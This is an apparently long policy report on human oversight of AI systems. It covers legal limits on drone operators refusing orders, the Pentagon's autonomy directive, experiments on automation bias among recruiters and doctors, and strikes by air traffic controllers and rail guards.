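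She might also refuse an order that breaches the directive itself, such as one to use a weapon that lacks the senior officials' required approval. The Manual treats a general order as unlawful if it contradicts lawful orders from higher up, and a defence lawyer could apply the same reasoning here. This is a decent argument, but the captain may tell her that a waiver exists, and she will rarely be able to check.

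A separate law protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Like the EU's whistleblower rules, it covers reporting but not the refusal itself. The captain can immediately replace the sergeant with another trained operator. The directive requires the military to certify operators' training, which limits his choice, but a unit that depends on its drones probably has more than one person who can fly them.

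### Refusing together

Refusing together strengthened works councils, but it makes a soldier's crime more serious. Service members commit mutiny, which carries a maximum penalty of death, if they refuse orders together with the intent to override lawful military authority. If all six drone operators in a company agreed to stop launching until the software improved, prosecutors could argue that they intended to override that authority.

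Federal law also prevents soldiers from forming an organisation to bargain for them. Congress banned military unions in 1978 (section 976 of title 10 of the US Code), after a union of federal employees had considered enrolling service members. Service members on active duty may not knowingly join an organisation that bargains over their conditions of service, or one that strikes or demonstrates to change them. Nobody may organise a military strike or bargain with the government on soldiers' behalf. Individuals who break this law risk up to five years in prison.

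Soldiers may still join associations that do not bargain or strike, and they can complain through official channels. An association of drone operators could probably publish an article on the weaknesses of target-recognition software, but it could not threaten to withhold its members' work.

Even encouraging others to refuse can be a crime. Howard Levy, an army doctor, refused to train special forces medics during the Vietnam War and told enlisted men that Black soldiers should refuse to go to Vietnam. A court-martial convicted him, and in *Parker v. Levy* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the military law used to convict him. The Court held that soldiers have weaker free speech protections than civilians because the armed forces depend on obedience.

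There is a strong case for these rules. An army whose members can vote on whether to fight endangers its own government and itself, and operators who could switch off a missile defence during a pay dispute might get their shipmates killed. But the rules also mean that operators could not legally use their place in the system to bargain over a government's lawful but deeply unpopular orders.

### The overdue rewrite

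The department can also change the directive without asking the people who work under it. The 2023 rewrite left the core unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The White House memorandum NSPM-11, of 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for the next version.

The department may have finished that version without publishing it, though it would still have to notify Congress. The latest news about its plans for autonomous weapons concerns a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for the command to be working. None of the milestones in Vincent's report concerns the directive. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 text remains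 the best guide to what operators and commanders may do.

NSPM-11 indicates some of what the president wants from the new directive, which must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. It does not repeat the phrase "human judgment", although it criticises America's competitors for using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

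Respect for the chain of command could help people keep control of machines if it means that no weapon may act outside a commander's orders. But it does not protect an operator from the commander, and a version of the directive written mainly around this idea could move human judgment further up the hierarchy, leaving a sergeant to carry out a captain's decision.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty revision could weaken testing and increase the risk of friendly fire. He asked about any change that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz was less worried and told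 NOTUS that he trusted the military to care about the reliability of its weapons, but he still thought Congress should put the human role into law.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write the senior review into law in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let human operators supervise them, intervene or end an operation, and take manual control. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

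Liang sees this list as an attempt to define human judgment more clearly, while NOTUS found that the bill did not explain what such judgment would look like. Both have a point, because the list is fairly specific about equipment but does not settle how long an operator must look at a target or whether she may decline to attack it. "Ultimate human responsibility" does not necessarily include a power to refuse either, since investigators could blame a sergeant for a strike she had no power to refuse.

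Small qualifications could also weaken the requirements. S. 4682, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, would let operators supervise weapons only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could then design a missile without a radio link and argue that supervision was neither appropriate nor practicable.

The House version is shorter. According to Liang, it instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy to address many of the same issues, but gives it more freedom over the details. There is a reasonable case for that approach. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that innovation could make a policy outdated within six months, and Congress rarely amends a law that quickly. The disadvantage is that the department can loosen its own rules just as quickly.

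The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, a vote to begin considering the committee's bill failed on 14 July. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, and a new motion to take up the bill on 27 July. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

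The department is preparing to act without Congress where it can. The Senate committee wanted the law to create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The November memo that Vincent obtained states that, if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### A supplier that reserved the right to refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could keep a power that soldiers lack. Liang recounts that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its terms' safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts.

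Anthropic's restriction on weapons went further than the department's own policy, because the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software firm. But a company that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy from another supplier, and punishing the company for those limits goes well beyond declining to buy.

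The courts have divided over the case. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

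Anthropic could at least refuse without committing a crime, and it could explain its reasons in public and sue. But NSPM-11 makes such refusals riskier for other suppliers. The White House told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, even if they are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year where they still need the company. They must also speed up the adoption of advanced models from several suppliers, which would make it easier to replace a supplier that refused.

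## How often human overseers overrule the machine

Legal authority to overrule a machine protects people only if the overseer notices its mistakes and acts on them. Experiments can measure how often overseers fail to do this, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong or biased. Workplace records usually show how often people disagreed with the machine, but not how often its outputs were wrong or biased.

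### Two hiring experiments

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for job interviews. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

Participants favoured white and non-white applicants at similar rates when they had no AI advice or balanced advice. When a simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

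Participants who rated the advice as poor still moved a long way towards it. Experience of hiring made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough to deal with this problem.

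Most of these people were not recruiters, and because the applicants were equally good on paper, the AI's recommendation could act as a tie-breaker. A recruiter choosing between unequal candidates can also consider the differences between them.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen person performed well. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,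 Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

These professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether fair or biased.

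The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they overruled the AI partly to suit that preference. Frequent overriding therefore did little to help applicants, because people were not overruling the AI to correct its bias.

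### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Questions in medical experiments usually have a right answer, so researchers can tell useful overrides from harmful ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

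When a physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician resisted the AI's advice about 65 per cent of the time. Sources that help an overseer check an output can also make a bad output more convincing. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, compared with only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

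*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians in that study less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. They had a time limit for half the images. Overall the AI improved their performance, but about 7 per cent of the time bad advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number when hurried, but it did not make these errors more frequent.

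More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Experience also helped in a pre-2025 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The radiologists might have stopped trusting a real product sooner if it had been wrong in nearly a third of cases.

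### Why agreeing is easier

Psychologists usually explain automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions by name, as a problem of attention. People stop looking for contrary evidence once a machine has given them an answer. They are also more likely to defer to the machine when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

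Employers can unintentionally add to the effort of overruling the machine. Suppose the logistics company asks its recruiter to write a reason whenever she overrules the CV screener, but not when she agrees with it. If each reason takes four minutes, 30 overrides take her two extra hours, while 30 acceptances take almost no extra time. If she also has a daily quota, she has to make up those two hours. The company could ask for a short reason either way, or for a reason in a random sample of cases, so that agreeing isn't always quicker.

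Some workloads are too large for even a diligent overseer to review properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review one properly and C the reviewers' available time. The delivery platform with three reviewers for 1,000 flagged accounts in a day fails this condition if a proper review takes longer than 86 seconds.

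An organisation in this position may not notice the damage, because it learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. If a share p of V outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the organisation learns of Vpd errors and misses the other Vp(1 − d). Suppose the CV screener rejects 600 people, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and recruiters catch a fifth of the errors. The company then learns of six wrongful rejections, while another 24 applicants wrongly lose their chance. A manager could easily read six corrections in 600 rejections as proof that the screener works.

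There is field evidence that less time produces weaker review, though it comes from patent offices rather than AI. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are on average less likely to be valid. These examiners are experienced, so training alone probably would not solve the problem.

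### Clerks, insurers' doctors and judges

In some older cases, people who could overrule software almost never did. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, wrote for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the process was objective. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

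The American health insurer Cigna used software to compare claims with a list of tests it considered acceptable for each diagnosis, and company doctors had to sign off the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and defended the process as a way to speed up payment for routine tests. But 1.2 seconds is not enough time to open a patient's file, so the doctors were signing off denials in bulk.

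Judges seem to overrule software much more readily. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies have found frequent overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding by Stevenson that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

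Unlike a Polish clerk, a judge who disagrees with a risk score does not usually have to worry about a supervisor. Judges also expect to make decisions themselves. Both facts may help to explain the gap in override rates, and the first would support protecting overseers from reprisal, but the tools and decisions differ too much to be sure. Independence does not guarantee good overrides. *Man and machine* cites one study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, and other evidence that departures from algorithmic advice may reflect racial bias.

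### The time spent approving targets

The most serious reports of hurried approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for attack. Officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military rejected this account and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

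At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, of which about 18 would be mistakes at the reported error rate. What the officer checks matters as well as the time spent. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman wrongly marked by the system, but not a man who wasn't a militant.

Witnesses raised a similar concern in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation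 in time to prevent harm. She added that in many situations the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

Her testimony also concerned software that only recommends targets, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may not cover such software. She testified as an expert and did not measure how often such approvals go wrong.

More time would not solve every problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in the same place, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had the authority to refuse, but none of his sources gave him a reason to.

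He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he still wants a human to make the decision in close combat. His account suggests that an overseer needs some information from outside the machine. If software combines all the sensor data into one recommendation, the person approving it may have nothing to check it against.

### Lost skills and misplaced blame

Overseers may also get worse at catching errors the longer they work with a system. Before the AI Act became law, the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

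Some medical evidence supports the worry that people lose skill when they rely on AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found such growths in about 28 per cent of examinations before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

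Overseers can gain leverage over a company even as their judgment gets worse from lack of practice. A recruiter who no longer reads many CVs will probably miss more of the screening software's errors. But if her colleagues have also lost the habit, the company can't easily go back to reading applications by hand, so stopping the software would disrupt hiring more.

The overseer may also take the blame for errors that she had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 essay. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight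 447 in 2009. She argued that blaming the operators, even where they had made mistakes, hid how much the design of the system had contributed.

Ramos had made the decision to fire himself, and he immediately told his commander that he was responsible for it. That was fair, but it would be much less fair for someone to take responsibility in a unit that expected an approval every 20 seconds.

Fear of blame could make an overseer more or less likely to overrule the machine. She might examine each case more carefully because her name is on it. But if she follows the machine and it is wrong, she can say that everyone else followed it too, while if she wrongly overrules it, she alone is to blame. Some mistakes are also more visible than others. An applicant she wrongly rejects will probably never appear in the company's records again, but if she accepts a forklift driver the machine rejected and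 he damages a loading bay, the company will have a record of it.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies, compared the oversight they required with evidence on how people behave, and found that people mostly could not provide it. The policies therefore gave governments a reason to adopt flawed or contested algorithms without fixing them, since a human would supposedly catch the mistakes. They also allowed the agency or the software firm to blame the human when something went wrong.

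He wanted the agency, rather than the clerk, to bear the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decided whether to approve the system. He did not conclude that governments should simply remove the human overseers.

A low override rate may mean the system works well. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions in each of three offices (invented figures).

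| Office | Machine's errors | Errors the overseers catch | Correct outputs they wrongly overrule | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 190 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 95 | 12% | 120 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but the overseers in A make no mistakes, while those in B miss almost all of the machine's errors. Office C overrules the machine most often and more than doubles the number of errors. The Polish figure alone could therefore reflect either excellent software or negligent review. The reasons Niklas gave for the clerks' behaviour make excellent software a less likely explanation.

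Overseers can do harm by ignoring good advice, as they do in office C. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

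As models improve, accuracy is becoming a weaker reason for a human check on tasks like these, but oversight has other purposes too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias could reflect a decision to tolerate some human error to keep power over decisions from shifting to machines. That choice is defensible, though it harms people whom overseers wrongly reject.

Another reply to Green is that better design and staffing could produce more useful overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling overseers plainly that they may override the machine, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and showing them its confidence and limits when they decide. It also recommends that overseers' careers not suffer for overriding where managers measure throughput.

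These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for design changes is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking AI agents' work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. Asking overseers to form their own view first does not solve the problem either. The dermatologists and pathologists had done so, and some still abandoned correct answers.

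Extra staff may be a safer choice, given what happens to patent examiners when they have less time. But staff cost money, and companies often buy such software to cut costs. Green's proposal has the advantage of making an organisation weigh that trade-off before adopting the system.

### Catching an error and refusing an order

Most of this research measures whether people notice that a machine is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that the empirical work relies mainly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants can usually disagree with the computer without angering a manager or risking their jobs. The recruiter who wants to stop the screener against her manager's wishes has already noticed the problem, but she still needs to be willing to defy him.

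People can be good at spotting errors and bad at refusing orders, or the reverse. At least seven American prosecutors resigned rather than help drop the case against Eric Adams, and they needed no special vigilance to see what they were being asked to do. A radiologist who is excellent at spotting tumours might still obey a hospital manager who tells her to stop questioning the software.

The Joint Research Centre's study gives a small hint about the second kind of behaviour, from interviews with 13 of the professionals who took part in its experiment. They saw themselves as representing their employers and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override. Interviews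 with 13 volunteers about hypothetical conflicts are not much evidence, but they suggest that people who overrule a computer nearly half the time may still be reluctant to go against their employer.

In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. In a later version, two people working with Milgram posed as participants and refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 real participants then continued to the end. The setting was unlike an office and nobody's salary was at stake, but the result suggests that someone who would obey alone may refuse once others have.

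Poor error-catching could still keep reviewers from refusing an order they object to. Suppose a delivery platform wants to remove couriers for going on strike, and its software lists them as suspected account-renters. The reviewers might all be willing to refuse an order to punish strikers, but if they have 86 seconds for each case and the evidence looks plausible, they may close the accounts without realising they have received one. A reviewer who knows about the strike could stop work altogether without having to spot any false accusations.

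## Strikes and collective refusal by people in legally required safety roles

If the law forbids a service to run without a human overseer on duty, a strike by overseers can shut down the whole service. But the more people depend on a service, the more willing governments are to restrict strikes in it, so overseers who could shut down a vital service may have no right to strike.

Air traffic controllers hold a legally required safety role. During one day of coordinated action in Europe, only about 300 of the usual 2,000 flights ran in France, according to Eurofound's *Air traffic controllers stage international action*. Yet the ITF, a global federation of transport unions, complains that many countries ban all industrial action by controllers.

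### When the law may forbid a strike

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. Its committee on freedom of association accepts strike bans during acute national emergencies, for officials who exercise state authority, and in essential services. The ILO's *Freedom of Association*, a digest of the committee's decisions, defines essential services as those whose interruption would endanger "the life, personal safety or health" of some or all of the population. The threat must be clear and imminent, and economic damage alone is not enough.

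The committee counts hospitals, electricity, water and air traffic control as essential, but not railways, ports, banks or airline pilots. One possible reason for separating controllers from pilots is that a plane without a pilot stays on the ground, while a plane that loses its controller may already be in the air. The committee also treats go-slows and mass sick leave by controllers as strikes, because they can be just as dangerous.

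A service can also become essential if a strike lasts long enough. A long refuse collection strike, for example, could threaten public health. Some people who work in an essential service, such as hospital gardeners, should keep the right to strike. Anyone who loses that right should get impartial arbitration with binding awards in return.

Governments can also require a minimum service, the level of operation that must continue during a strike. The ILO's committee accepts this in essential services, in other important public services, and when a long strike could cause a national crisis. Unions should help set the level, and an independent body should settle disagreements, because an employer deciding alone could set it so high that the strike would have little effect.

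CESI, a European union confederation, made a similar objection to a European Commission plan to keep flights over a country running during air traffic controllers' strikes. Some control centres handle almost no other flights, so their staff would in effect lose the right to strike. CESI added that the Netherlands, with low minimum service levels, has had almost no controllers' strikes, while France, with high levels, has had many. This is weak evidence that high minimums cause strikes, since France may have adopted them because it had so many.

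National laws differ a good deal from the ILO's tests. A 2015 survey, reproduced alongside the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021), found that Nigeria treated all public services as essential. In South Africa, employers and unions in an essential service could agree on a minimum service, and staff not needed for it could then strike.

### The World Court's opinion

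The ILO's Convention 87, which 158 countries have ratified, protects workers' freedom to organise but does not mention strikes. In 2012, employers' representatives walked out of an ILO committee over how broad a right to strike the ILO's experts had inferred from the text. The ILO eventually asked the UN's highest court to decide whether the convention protects the right to strike.

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that the convention protects the right to strike. The court declined to determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of that right. Its opinion is not binding, as Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) notes, and the United States has not ratified the convention.

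An overseer could therefore cite the opinion to show that workers in general may strike, but not to establish whether her own job is an essential service. It could still help her indirectly, because the judges said they could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, which developed the essential-services test. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, welcome this and contrast it with the approach of recent British governments. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the opinion as a turning point but probably not the end of the argument.

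### A train driver and four teachers

European human rights law is binding and has produced two rather different results. In *Ognevenko v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Moscow train driver who joined a one-day strike over pay in April 2008. Russian law banned strikes by railway workers whose work kept trains moving. The railway dismissed him for refusing to work that day and for an earlier offence of stopping a train 50 metres past the platform.

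The driver argued that his absence had made no difference, because replacements were already driving the strikers' trains when he arrived at 10.30. The Russian government blamed the strike for delays and dangerously crowded platforms. The Court followed the ILO in holding that railways are not an essential service. It added that even if they were, a complete ban on strikes would need "solid evidence", and economic losses would not justify one. It found that Russia had violated the driver's freedom of association.

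Novitz (2019), in *Protecting the right to strike in the ILO*, stresses that the judges relied directly on ILO standards. The same court gave those standards less weight in *Humpert v Germany* (2023). Four German teachers with civil-servant status had gone on strike during working hours, and their employers had disciplined them. The ILO's committee does not consider education an essential service and had rejected the argument that civil servants' special status justifies banning teachers from striking. The Court nevertheless upheld the ban by 16 votes to 1. It considered civil servants' conditions as a whole, including their jobs for life, their right to sue for adequate pay and their unions' role in drafting rules on working conditions. The penalties were also mild, and the teachers could have worked as ordinary state employees with a right to strike.

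If a German benefits office used AI to assess claims, an overseer with civil-servant status could not strike, but an overseer who was an ordinary employee could. This would be true even if they did the same work and stopping the system would endanger nobody.

### The American ban and the strike of 1981

The United States forbids all federal employees from striking, whether they are museum guards or air traffic controllers. Federal law bars anyone who strikes against the government from holding a federal job and makes the strike a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison.

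On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike over pay, hours and retirement, although federal law barred them from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Their union, PATCO, lost its right to represent controllers that October. The government did not lift its ban on rehiring the strikers until 1993.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared for the strike. It kept air traffic control running with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers. Together they made up little more than a third of the normal workforce, so the FAA also cut flights, at first by about half at the busiest airports. Airlines were soon flying roughly three-quarters of their usual schedules. Officials expected to rebuild the workforce in two years, but it took most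 of a decade.

The controllers were right that nobody could quickly replace them. They seem to have underestimated how long the government would accept a smaller and more expensive system. Polls showed that most Americans approved of how Reagan handled the strike, which made the delays easier for him to tolerate.

### Spain puts its controllers under military orders

Spain's air traffic controllers had little public sympathy either. The government had published figures showing that many earned several hundred thousand euros a year, and it had already cut their pay. On 3 December 2010, at the start of a holiday weekend, the government approved a decree on their working hours. Large numbers of controllers left their posts or reported sick that afternoon, and Spain had to close most of its airspace. More than 600,000 people missed flights.

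The government put the military in charge of air traffic control that night. The next day it declared a state of alarm, the first since Spain's return to democracy, and placed the controllers under military authority. Anyone who still refused to work risked prison under military law. Most returned within hours, and the airspace reopened that afternoon.

Military officers could not have learned to run Spain's civilian airspace overnight, so the government used emergency powers to make the controllers return to work instead of replacing them. The controllers' action was harder to defend because they had not called a formal strike, with notice and an agreed minimum service. Spain's Constitutional Court rejected their challenge to the state of alarm in 2016.

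### Ten absences in 2019

Much smaller absences have sometimes coincided with a much better result for the controllers. The US government shut down on 22 December 2018 because Congress and President Donald Trump could not agree on funding for a border wall. Controllers had to keep working without pay. On 25 January 2019, the day they missed a second pay cheque, ten of them reportedly stayed away from two control centres, six in Virginia and four in Florida. The FAA briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and delays spread along the East Coast. Trump agreed to reopen the government a few hours later.

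The absences probably added to the pressure on Trump to end the shutdown, but he had other reasons. The shutdown had lasted 35 days, polls were turning against him, and six Republican senators had voted the day before for a bill to end it. The controllers' union said it did not condone any coordinated action. No one showed that the controllers had coordinated their sick calls, so the government had no strike to prosecute or leader to dismiss.

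The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. At the end of October, the FAA reported that nearly 80 per cent of air traffic controllers were absent at facilities in the New York area. From 7 November, it ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports, at first by 4 per cent and later by 6 per cent. Airlines cancelled more than 2,500 flights on 9 November, and the Senate advanced a bill to end the shutdown that night. Trump threatened to dock the pay of controllers who stayed away and promised bonuses to those who had not missed a day.

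Missed food benefits and unpaid federal staff elsewhere also pushed senators towards a deal, so nobody can say how much the disrupted flights mattered. The controllers got only what the government already owed them. Voters can easily sympathise with people who refuse to work unpaid, and might have been less patient with the same absences in support of a 20 per cent pay rise.

### Trains that can leave without a guard

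In Britain, the dispute was over whether trains had to carry a guard at all. The operator of Southern trains, south of London, wanted drivers to close the doors, which guards had done on many routes. Under its plan, guards would become on-board supervisors, and a train could leave without one in exceptional circumstances. The guards' union, the RMT, began a long series of strikes in April 2016, arguing that passengers needed a second safety-trained person on every train.

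No general law required a guard, and roughly a third of British passenger trains already ran with the driver controlling the doors. The rail regulator concluded in January 2017 that Southern's method could be safe with suitable equipment, procedures and trained staff. The company introduced the new role despite the strikes. As fewer trains depended on a guard, each further strike had less effect.

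The drivers had far more leverage. When members of their union, Aslef, went on strike over the same change on 13 December 2016, Southern cancelled all its trains, more than 2,000 of them. In November 2017, Aslef members accepted a 28.5 per cent pay rise over five years and a promise that trains would carry a second person except in defined circumstances. Guards on some other networks did better than Southern's. Northern, for example, agreed in 2019 to keep a conductor on every train.

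Rules on AI oversight could follow a similar course. If engineers can show that software runs safely without human overseers, employers will be tempted to try to get the requirement changed instead of negotiating with the overseers.

### What decided the disputes

| Dispute | Who could fill in | Service with the post empty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controllers, 1981 | Supervisors, non-strikers, military | Fewer flights | Over 11,000 dismissed |
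| Spanish controllers, 2010 | Almost nobody at short notice | Airspace closed | Military orders, back in about a day |
| US controllers, January 2019 | Almost nobody at short notice | Flights delayed or held | Shutdown ended that day |
| US controllers, late 2025 | Almost nobody at short notice | Up to 6% fewer flights at 40 airports | Shutdown ended after 43 days |
| Southern guards, from 2016 | Drivers and on-board supervisors | Trains could run after the change | Company changed the role |
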